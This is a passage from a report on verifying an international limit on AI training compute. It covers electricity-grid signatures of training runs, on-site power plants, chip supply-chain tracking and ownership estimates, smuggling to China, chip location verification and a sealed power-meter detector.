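A utility would certainly notice a new 10-megawatt customer, and would normally know its name and business. A monitor could then usefully check whether the load fits the business at that address, since a steady 10 megawatts is normal for a paper mill but very odd for a furniture warehouse. In a similar point about combining methods, Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data centre that looks like an ordinary building in a satellite image may still draw far too much power for one, and that the two kinds of evidence are independent.

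Reading a site's electricity use from outside works less well where data centres cluster. Demand in the load pocket around Loudoun County, Virginia, reaches 4,248 megawatts, according to preliminary findings by the utility Dominion Energy included with Wharton (2026), *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Another 13 megawatts would raise that by only 0.3 per cent.

Outside the utility's own records, electricity figures soon become too aggregated to reveal a training run. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent economists' use of energy consumption to question China's reported economic growth, but those economists were looking for errors in a national total. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use one millionth of the electricity China uses in a year, which is about 10,000 terawatt-hours.

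### The shape of the load over a day

Koopmanschap and Barten describe power monitoring as a search through utility records for loads that are high and continuous. This rules out offices, shops and schools, which use far more power by day than by night, but not the kinds of customer in the top row of the table, which all run round the clock or nearly so.

In principle, the daily curve could also help to separate training from inference, because demand for inference follows users' waking hours. Serving customers in several time zones would flatten the curve, though, and filling the quiet hours with other work would flatten it further. Bitcoin mines might be easier to exclude, since miners in Texas often switch off when electricity prices spike, which would be costly for an operator in the middle of a training run.

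The utility also has readings of the site's electricity use over short intervals, but only if its meter records them. These readings are no easier to get from a distance than the site's total use.

### Swings of a few seconds

Thousands of chips compute and pause together in each training iteration, which should produce a regular oscillation on the grid. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from a US government laboratory, puts the usual frequency between 0.1 and 1 hertz, or one cycle every one to ten seconds.

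Grid operators already have suitable instruments. Phasor measurement units report voltage and current from points across a grid, typically 30 or 60 times a second, using synchronised clocks. Engineers have used them for two decades to track oscillations between 0.1 and 2 hertz.

In July 2025 Dominion's operators saw the power on a 230-kilovolt line swing by 10 to 15 megawatts. Another line had just gone out of service, so they suspected that the grid was becoming unstable. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) traced the swing to a 100-megawatt data centre. They broke the power readings down by frequency and found a peak at 0.4 hertz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds. They then compared how strongly each line took part in this oscillation, which pointed to the data centre. Finally, they found that the changes in power there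 were driving the changes in voltage.

The same rhythm had been there before the outage, so the outage had not caused it. The outage made the swing obvious by forcing all of the data centre's supply onto one line.

The signal did not travel far from the data centre. The nearest power station, with a capacity of 700 megawatts, showed no relevant response. The line from the data centre ended at a large substation, where the swing in power divided among two transformers and three other lines until little remained on any of them. A monitor would have needed readings from the lines that supply the site, which Dominion owns.

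Mishra and colleagues then examined about a year of records for the same load. The main rhythm in the summer of 2024 was 0.7 hertz, which did not appear again. The most common rhythm was 0.2 hertz, and the 0.4-hertz rhythm appeared only after nearly a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days. This would fit a site that ran a series of different training jobs, but Mishra and colleagues call the behaviour a "load duty cycle" and do not say what the chips were computing. The most common rhythm is slower than the 0.5 to 1.5 hertz that Kimpson and colleagues assumed in their simulated detector, so a detector limited to that range could have missed it.

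Groups of generators in different regions also swing against each other naturally, at rates below 1 hertz, which is why Dominion's operators first suspected instability. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a May 2026 alert from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, grouped AI training with electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations onto the grid. A steelworks is easy to recognise in a satellite image, so a monitor who knows where the load is should be able to tell an arc furnace from AI training.

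Faster oscillations usually come from power electronics and have little to do with the computation. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a swing at about 14.7 hertz that Dominion recorded for about two hours. The data centre's owner confirmed that its backup-power units had caused it. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large-Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) lists swings in Texas of about 40 megawatts in July 2024 and about 50 megawatts in October 2024, the latter at 23 hertz.

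Chatterjee and colleagues trace the October swing to a cryptocurrency mine and show that the standard instruments mismeasured it. A unit reporting 30 times a second registered a swing of 25 megawatts at 7.5 hertz, half the true size and a third of the true frequency. The frequency was wrong because the samples were too far apart to follow the swing, the same effect that makes a wagon wheel seem to turn slowly backwards on film. The iteration cycle is slow enough to avoid this error.

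In all of these cases, engineers used grid data to identify the site or equipment responsible, but nobody used it to work out that a site was training a model. Scher and Thiergart think it "likely difficult" to classify what chips are doing from measures such as power consumption when a state is trying to deceive the monitor. Based on the Dominion records, trying to detect training this way seems worthwhile at a site whose owner cooperates, because a monitor could compare a year of rhythms in the site's electricity use with the owner's log of jobs.

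### Sudden drops and how far they travel

Data centres cause much larger disturbances when they protect themselves from voltage dips. Their control systems switch the computers to batteries and then to generators, which removes the load from the grid within seconds. Line faults in northern Virginia caused sudden load losses of about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 and 1,800 in February 2025.

The largest case came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on a Dominion line at 07:56. Protection equipment cut off the fault in a few hundredths of a second and then tried several times to restore the line, as designed. In Dominion's preliminary timeline, about 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts. The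 grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, rose to 60.092.

Ting Labs, a company with 1.4 million networked sensors at customers' premises, recorded the same rise across the whole Eastern Interconnection, the shared grid of eastern North America. Some of the sensors were thousands of miles from Virginia. This account comes from the company's own publicity, but it fits well-understood physics. All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, so a surplus of power anywhere speeds them all up.

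Data centres therefore produce a signal that can be detected across a continent without their owners' help. However, frequency is nearly the same everywhere, so a monitor can learn little from it about where a load is. Voltage does depend on location, but changes in it fade quickly with distance, and the large ones stayed mostly in northern Virginia and Maryland. With synchronised sensors, an analyst can work out where a big disturbance began from the order in which the sensors respond, but this is much harder for a small, continuous swing.

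The signal is also small. A loss of 3,800 megawatts of load moved the frequency by 0.092 hertz, so if the change is proportional to the lost load, a 13-megawatt site switching off would move it by about 0.0003 hertz. Kimpson and colleagues' figures imply a 25-megawatt swing for 100,000 chips. That would move the frequency by at most 0.0006 hertz, and in practice by less, because the spinning mass of the generators resists a change that reverses every half-second. Ordinary mismatches between supply and demand move the frequency tens of times more than this throughout the day.

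Averaging over hours can still reveal a rhythm in such noise if the rhythm stays regular. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) describes a simulation in which a data centre's 1-hertz power swing showed up in grid frequency over a wide area, with a coherence above 0.6 (1 means that two signals match perfectly). But the simulated grid had unstable modes near that frequency, which amplified the swing. Operators of well-run grids try to avoid that condition.

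The signal also stops at the edge of the grid. Texas has its own grid, and no alternating-current line connects China's grid to North America's. The same change in load shifts the frequency more on a small grid. Ireland's grid operator recorded drops of 74 to 387 megawatts in data-centre load between 2022 and 2025, and the frequency changed by as much as 0.26 hertz a second.

Even a recorded drop in electricity use reveals little about the customer. Cheerla counts 32 drops of at least 100 megawatts in Texas since January 2023. Cryptocurrency mines were involved in 28, and the largest drop from any other kind of load was 818 megawatts, from motor drives. One Virginia site shed a fifth of its load during one voltage dip and all of it during a shallower one weeks later. In July 2026 customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, and their computers could have kept working on backup power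 throughout, so a gap in the utility's record doesn't prove that computing stopped.

### Rules that make the load smoother

These swings can build up oscillations between regions or strain the shafts of nearby generators, so several grid operators have set or proposed limits. The last column of the table is a rough conversion based on figures from Kimpson and colleagues, which imply that each chip in a training run contributes a swing of about 255 watts. The conversion is least accurate for Southern Company and Long Island, because they limit the power in narrow frequency bands.

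| Grid company | Limit on repeated swings | H100s in step that would just comply |
|---|---|---|
| American Transmission Company (upper Midwest) | 25 MW | 100,000 |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 10 MW within 5 seconds | 40,000 |
| Southern Company (US south-east) | 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 hertz | 40,000 |
| Long Island Power Authority (New York) | 10 MW between 1 and 5 hertz | 40,000 |
| AESO (Alberta) | 16 kW in any tenth of a second | 300 |

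The Alberta figure assumes that power rises and falls once a second, so it can rise for at most half a second, or by 80 kilowatts, before falling again. An outside observer would have almost nothing to measure at such a site. Elsewhere, the rules mainly limit the size of the signal. In Texas, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have to smooth its load until its power swings looked no larger from outside than those of a 40,000-chip cluster. A month-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips would produce swings of about 2.5 megawatts and comply without smoothing.

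Operators can smooth the load with on-site storage that charges while the chips pause and discharges while they compute. How well this works is uncertain, since Cheerla found that researchers had mostly tested proposed remedies on unvalidated facility models. A smooth load will stop being suspicious once the rules require one. The chips' power use still rises and falls behind the storage, but only an instrument inside the site could record it.

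The same rules should lead to more measurement, because operators have to check compliance. SPP, which runs the grid in the central United States, plans to require higher-resolution recorders at large loads. Monitors would get better data, but the signal they are trying to detect would be weaker.

### Power plants on the site

A site that generates its own electricity may leave no grid record. Few operating data centres do this, but it is very common among planned ones. The National Law Review article cites an estimate that 1 per cent of new sites above 500 megawatts generate their own power today and that more than 25 per cent will by 2030. Thomas, who runs the research company Cleanview, identified 59 American data centres planning about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, over a quarter of all planned capacity in the country. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) gives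 177 gigawatts for planned gas plants alone, and estimates that on-site gas will supply 2.5 gigawatts, about a quarter of the power Anthropic has contracted for.

Fortune reports that developers are turning to these plants because a grid connection can take years, but that not all of the proposals are likely to go ahead. It also reports that developers can build them without approval from the utility or the regional grid operator. An outside monitor would then have neither approval records nor utility meter readings to check.

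But a data centre that generates its own electricity from gas is easier to see. A simple-cycle gas turbine turns roughly 35 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity and releases the rest as exhaust at around 500 °C. A 13-megawatt data centre supplied this way would burn 37 megawatts of gas and give off nearly three times as much heat as one on grid power.

The exhaust is also hot enough to affect thermal images. An ideal surface at 500 °C radiates about 20 kilowatts per square metre. If the stack opening measures 3 square metres, a satellite directly above it could record the equivalent of up to 60 kilowatts in a single 3.5-metre pixel. That is nearly as much as the estimated 68 kilowatts of extra radiation from all the site's cooling equipment, which fills about 40 pixels. Combined-cycle plants use the exhaust to make steam and release much cooler gas, but they account for little of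 the capacity at Anthropic's sites, 80 per cent of which is simple-cycle turbines and engines, according to Better Data Center Project.

The 13-megawatt site would also burn nearly 3 million cubic metres of gas over 33 days, which normally requires a pipeline and a gas company with its own meter. Turbines are not specific to AI, since factories, hospitals and small power stations use them too. But a power plant with no customers on the grid and no factory beside it would give an analyst a reason to look more closely.

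### Who can obtain the readings

Koopmanschap and Barten list utility cooperation as a requirement for power monitoring, whereas a state can use satellites alone. Wasil and colleagues nevertheless count power monitoring as a method that needs no consent, because a state could obtain grid data by espionage or place its own measuring devices on the grid. These devices can be ordinary and numerous, as in the Ting network. But they have to be on the same grid as the suspect, and to detect a single training run they would have to be close to the site. By the definitions used here, electricity monitoring is only partly remote, because although the instruments can stay outside the site, someone in the suspect's country has to provide the data for all but the largest disturbances.

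An agreement could oblige utilities to provide data on electricity use, much as states host seismic stations under the test-ban treaty. A registration system that could support this is starting to appear for other reasons. A draft NERC rule would require the owners and operators of computing sites to register if the site draws 50 megawatts or more and connects at 100 kilovolts or above. It would cover AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software services. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, 50 megawatts supplies about 38,000 chips, enough for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 33 days.

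Other grid rules start at similar sizes. Texas defines a large load as 75 megawatts, Australia's new rules begin above 30, and Ting Labs gives 20 megawatts as the figure in a current US federal proceeding. These thresholds make sense for grid reliability, but a 13-megawatt site would fall below all of them, so a treaty with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would need its own register.

A register also depends on honest entries, and in many countries the government controls the utility. A monitor could check the records by comparing the total on customers' meters with the power stations' output. The two never match, because lines and transformers lose power as heat, typically around 5 per cent. In Dominion's area, a 5 per cent loss at the record demand of 25,192 megawatts, reached in July 2026, would be about 1,260 megawatts. Leaving a 13-megawatt customer out of the records would raise the apparent losses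 by about 1 per cent, which is less than losses vary with the weather.

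## Tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre

A monitor has little to compare a government's electricity records with, but it can compare a government's chip records with those of the companies that handle the chips before they reach a data centre. Nearly all AI chips are made in a few factories, most of them outside the countries a monitor would suspect. Monitors need these supply records because distant sensors can't detect a stored chip, and a working chip gives off only heat and radio noise that fades within a short distance. They therefore have to count chips along the supply chain, which is a form of on-site monitoring.

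### Where chips can be counted

AI chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses these machines to make the logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Semiconductor Engineering puts TSMC's share of logic chips for AI data centres at "essentially 100%". Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic running: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a single package by a process called CoWoS, for which Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield.

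TSMC's share is a little lower if the count includes Huawei, a Chinese company that designs its own AI chips and must increasingly rely on Chinese factories because of American sanctions. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. Huawei's share was therefore about 3 per cent of the total. But Huawei sells almost entirely within China, where it overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Inspectors at TSMC's factories would miss the chips Huawei has made in China, so China would have to admit inspectors to its own factories for those chips to be counted.

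The best place to count AI chips is the packaging stage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Most of the other advanced logic goes into phones, computers and other products. An inspector counting logic wafers would therefore have to separate AI chips from a large number of others, while nearly everything on a CoWoS line is an AI chip. The memory also provides an independent count. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so 100,000 H100s should use half a million stacks, and the memory makers' sales should match TSMC's output after allowing for defects.

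Under the full tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today, partly because there are few enough factories that governments could stop all production as a last resort. They did not study the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be large. They also expect secret chip factories to become feasible if a treaty's limit falls far enough for simpler chips to be useful. Even then, a chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

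### The ownership ledger

Tracking would begin only with an agreement. Until then, outsiders can use company accounts to make a rougher estimate of how many chips are unaccounted for. They start with the number of chips produced, then subtract those they can trace to an owner and those that have failed or been scrapped. Koopmanschap and Barten published such a calculation in July 2026, using Epoch AI's estimates.

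| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million |
| Not traced to a named company | 4.5 million |
| Part of the 4.5 million attributed to China | 1.12 million |
| Part of the 4.5 million attributed to other owners | 3.36 million |
| Failed or scrapped | No estimate |

They think that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

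The units that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips, so the number of physical chips can be very different. In its sales data, Epoch AI counts 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 46,554 H100-equivalents, or 0.32 each. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which makes Google's chips with TSMC, shipped about 800,000 of them, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each (according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*). An inspector who has to find a remainder of a million H100-equivalents therefore needs to know whether it is, for example, 400,000 new Google chips or more than 3 million A100s.

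Nobody outside the companies has a list of the chips' serial numbers, so public figures for who owns them are estimates. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's total sales from its revenue, then divides them among customers using analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending. Nvidia has said, for example, that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of that revenue in 2025 from about 11 per cent to 13 per cent, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's investment while its AI plans were growing.

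The remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors in either can change it completely. An error of five per cent in the 20.2 million figure would be about a million, as much as the whole unexplained remainder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of Google's own chips alone at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in which it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents from both the category and the world total.

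Timing causes another error. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server builder, and a data centre may not switch the chips on until weeks or months later. Shipments for the last quarter of 2025 come to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5 million a month. If chips take a month to get from the factory to a working data centre, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents are in transit at any moment, which is more than the million that are supposedly unaccounted for.

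The count also leaves out chips from before 2022, or before 2023 for Google's. It excludes unsold stock and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI considers few compared with Google's and Amazon's. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer graphics cards, which are slower but far more numerous.

### Who the other owners are

Most of the 3.36 million in the "other" category probably belong to legitimate businesses. The main group is smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. CoreWeave alone has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, which at 1.3 kilowatts per H100 would power about 650,000 H100s, nearly a fifth of the category. The rest includes research laboratories, companies that buy their own chips, and government-backed projects to build national computing capacity. Nvidia attributes about 15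 per cent of its AI sales in 2025 to such projects. Checking the largest owners would quickly reduce the number of chips left to account for, but Epoch AI says there are at least dozens more small cloud companies, and each check would clear fewer chips than the last.

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the United States joined an agreement, declarations from these five companies would cover most of that capacity.

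Knowing who owns a chip does not tell us where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, even when another company uses all of them. American companies also build data centres abroad. A separate Epoch AI estimate, published in October 2026 and based on customs records and domestic production, put 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. According to the ownership data, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things, but smuggled chips, which the ownership figure excludes, may account for part of the gap.

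### The largest site the remainder allows

If one owner had all of the million unexplained H100-equivalents at one site, that site would have about the same computing capacity as OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, one of the largest in the world. It could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 33 days. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 had a capacity of about 80,000 H100-equivalents, about a twelfth of the unexplained total.

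The million is only an upper limit on the number of chips at such a site. The chips are almost certainly spread across many owners in different countries, and some no longer work. A violator who collected a million H100s would need over a gigawatt of power to run them, and analysts have found much smaller sites in satellite images.

For a treaty between governments, though, the remainder can also understate how many chips could be hidden. It covers only chips without a known owner, and a government could cheat with chips whose owner is known. For example, analysts know roughly how many chips Chinese companies have bought, but the ledger doesn't show where the 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China are. If China declared only half of them, an undeclared site could have up to 560,000 H100-equivalents without using any chip from the "other" category. The same applies to the United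 States, on a larger scale.

The remainder is also little help in detecting the smallest violations. A 10²⁴ FLOP training run, which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits, needs about 1,000 H100s for 33 days, or 1/20,000 of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A calculation based on revenue could not reveal that so few chips were missing.

### What smuggling reveals about the records

Chip smuggling to China is the best available test of how well governments can track chips today. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third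 of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and newspaper investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for allegations that may be false and for undiscovered smuggling gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and reporters have counted between 70 and 100 of them.

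The result depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. The 282,000 known cases would imply about 350,000 in total if that share were 80 per cent, and 2.8 million if it were 10 per cent. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion and partly because catching one repeat offender tends to expose earlier shipments. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

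Other estimates are of similar size. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of their model of the dealers.

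Two cases make up most of the known total. In one, American prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with sending servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment specifies only 510 million dollars' worth that arrived there, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI counts the case as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. A court has yet to test the allegations.

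In the other case, reporters compared purchases with stock, as a treaty's inspectors would. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. According to Bloomberg, Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may be in storage, in transit or in China, so Epoch AI allows that China may have received none of them.

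Trade statistics can reveal a gap in the same way, because the exporting and importing countries both record a shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but rarely by a factor of six.

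Smugglers move small quantities as well as large ones. One case involved a college student with six chips. One dealer told reporters that his customers ordered 200 to 300 at a time, and about 350 are enough for a 33-day training run of 10²⁴ FLOP under the MIRI draft's assumptions. The smuggling shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can go missing when the seller's responsibility largely ends at delivery. It doesn't show that the kind of tracking Koopmanschap and Barten propose would fail, because no such tracking was in place. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for "Know Your Customer" rules, like those that require banks to establish who their clients are.

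### Chips that report their location

A chip gives off no signal that reveals its location, but engineers could add one. Scher and Thiergart describe how this might work. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the chip is at most

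distance = 150 kilometres × delay in milliseconds

away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Singapore can answer a server in the same city in a millisecond or two. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, needs at least 17 milliseconds and so can't pass for one in Singapore. Delays in the network can only make a chip appear further away than it is. The method therefore needs a server near each place where the chips are supposed to be.

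Estimating a chip's location from network delay is more useful for export controls than for a limit on training. A difference of a few milliseconds is enough to show an export authority whether a chip is still in Singapore or has moved to China. An inspector in China would want to know whether a chip is in a declared data centre or an undeclared one 50 kilometres away, but that distance adds only a third of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays can easily hide. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in this imprecision, because a state might accept a system that reveals only a chip's general area.

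This check works only if the chip's key stays secret. If someone extracted the key, another computer could answer in the chip's place, and the monitor couldn't tell from the replies. Scher and Thiergart think that today's chips probably need better protection against tampering. A missing reply could mean that the chip has failed, lost its connection or been moved to an undeclared site, so an agreement would need a rule for how long a chip could go without replying before inspectors visited.

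US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that export-controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location, and it would require exporters to report diverted chips. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification. The same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that it could. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from reply times.

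A voluntary feature will mostly report on owners who have nothing to hide. A compulsory one would produce better evidence, but China's reaction suggests that a state will resist it if only its rival controls the servers. Under a treaty, both sides would have to run the system or at least be able to inspect it.

### The chips already sold

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not locate those already sold. Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, inspectors would first locate every chip, by checking owners' declarations or by tracking it from the factory, and then keep it under observation. The first stage is easy for new chips. For the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, inspectors would have to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart point out that this needs no new technology and could start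 at once, but does require physical access. They also suggest attaching a second processor to older chips so that these could report their location, though inspectors would have to find the chips first.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if new chips can't escape tracking, the search for hidden ones is needed only once, when the agreement begins. The start date matters because chip sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025, companies would sell about 33 million in 2026. Google's shipments fit this trend, roughly doubling between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. A treaty that started at the end of 2026 would have to account for about 53 million H100-equivalents, more than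 two and a half times as many as a year earlier. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures that governments need to start early.

Once tracking begins, growth also makes untracked chips a smaller part of the total every year, and those chips eventually fail or become too costly to run. A violator relying on them would fall further behind the largest legal projects. But if the limit is an absolute number of FLOP, the danger from old chips shrinks much more slowly, because years after companies stop selling H100s, 1,000 of them will still be enough for the training run MIRI would prohibit.

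Inspectors of nuclear material have the same difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks plutonium and enriched uranium with a balance much like the chip ledger:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the opening stock is understated, the accounts can balance for years while the undeclared material stays hidden. North Korea gave the IAEA its opening declaration in 1992 and said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples at the plant and found signs that it had done so several times. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio of the two shows when each batch was separated. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

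Even an honest country can struggle to account for all its nuclear material. In 1996 the United States published a history of its plutonium since the 1940s and could not account for 2.8 of 111 tonnes, mostly because of measurement errors and poor early records. That gap was 350 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. For chips, an unexplained gap of a million H100-equivalents is 1,000 times the number needed for the training run that MIRI proposes to prohibit.

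Chips should be easier to count than plutonium, which factories handle partly as liquids and powders that they can measure only approximately. Each chip has a serial number, so a complete set of sales records could in principle account for every one. But chips have no equivalent of americium, which builds up in plutonium and helps inspectors estimate when it was separated. An inspector at a newly opened data centre can check each serial number against the manufacturer's list, but can't tell from an empty rack which chips it used to hold.

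## Measuring on site whether a training run is under way

With a complete list of serial numbers, inspectors would know which chips a data centre holds but not what the chips are doing. To find out, inspectors need instruments that record the chips' activity.

The test-ban treaty also provides for measurements on the ground after a remote alarm. Any member state may request an inspection, citing IMS data or information it has lawfully gathered itself. The treaty's Executive Council of 51 states has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must approve. Up to 40 inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across. They have 60 days, and the Council can add another 70. The inspected state can keep them out of sensitive sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. A state that makes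 a frivolous request may have to pay for the inspection.

This schedule works because an underground test leaves traces that last for weeks. The broken rock keeps shifting and causes tiny aftershocks, which portable seismometers can locate. Inspectors also pump gas out of the soil and test it for xenon and argon-37. Argon-37 forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the rock, and half of it decays every 35 days. Inspectors can also drill for radioactive samples if the Council agrees. By the time they arrive, the network has already narrowed the search to a single ellipse on the map.

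A finished training run leaves the chips, the building and the cooling plant unchanged. It produces only files, which the operator can move or delete. Inspectors who arrived six days after a run ended would have nothing left to measure, and no remote sensor could have shown that the site was training a model. Verification therefore depends mostly on instruments installed before the run starts.

A better precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps cameras and seals in nuclear plants that are allowed to operate. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes this comparison. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs if they run for longer in a different arrangement, much as the same chips can carry out a legal or a prohibited training run.

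### A meter on the supply cable

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for a power meter that inspectors attach to a site's incoming cable. The inspectors own the meter, choose its specification and seal it so that any tampering shows. The operator controls everything behind it. The detector has to determine whether the site is running its declared inference or a large training run instead. In the simulations, the site also runs four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs (further training of existing models) in either case, which together use a tenth of the power.

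The detector looks for the iteration cycle, the roughly once-a-second swing in a training cluster's power. In a power spectrum, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency, a regular cycle appears as a narrow spike, called a line. Inference handles a different mix of requests at every step, so its fluctuations spread over a broad band of frequencies. But the line moves during a training run because the length of the cycle keeps changing.

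The detector follows the line as it moves, using a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It works in five steps.

1. The software takes a five-minute recording with 20 readings a second and cuts it into 36 overlapping frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds and starts 8 seconds after the one before.
2. For each frame it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies one-sixteenth of a hertz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins.
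3. It divides the strength in each bin by the median of that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A bin of median strength scores 0, one 2.7 times as strong scores 1, and one 7.4 times as strong scores 2. A general rise in power therefore leaves the scores unchanged.
4. It picks one bin in each frame so as to form the best path through the recording. The path collects the score of every bin it passes through and loses one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames.
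5. It compares the average score of the best path with a threshold.

The score in the last two steps is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and L is the score from step 3. The penalty λ is 1, and the maximum is over all possible paths.

If a training run produces a line 7.4 times as strong as the median and the line never moves, V is 2. If the line moves one bin between each frame and the next, V is still (72 − 35) ÷ 36, or about 1.03. Inference also produces strong peaks in single frames, but the next frame's peak is usually many bins away, so a path that jumps between them loses more points than it gains.

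There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to try, so the software uses the Viterbi algorithm. It works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each bin. It can discard the others because the best path through a bin must begin with the best path to that bin. The whole search takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

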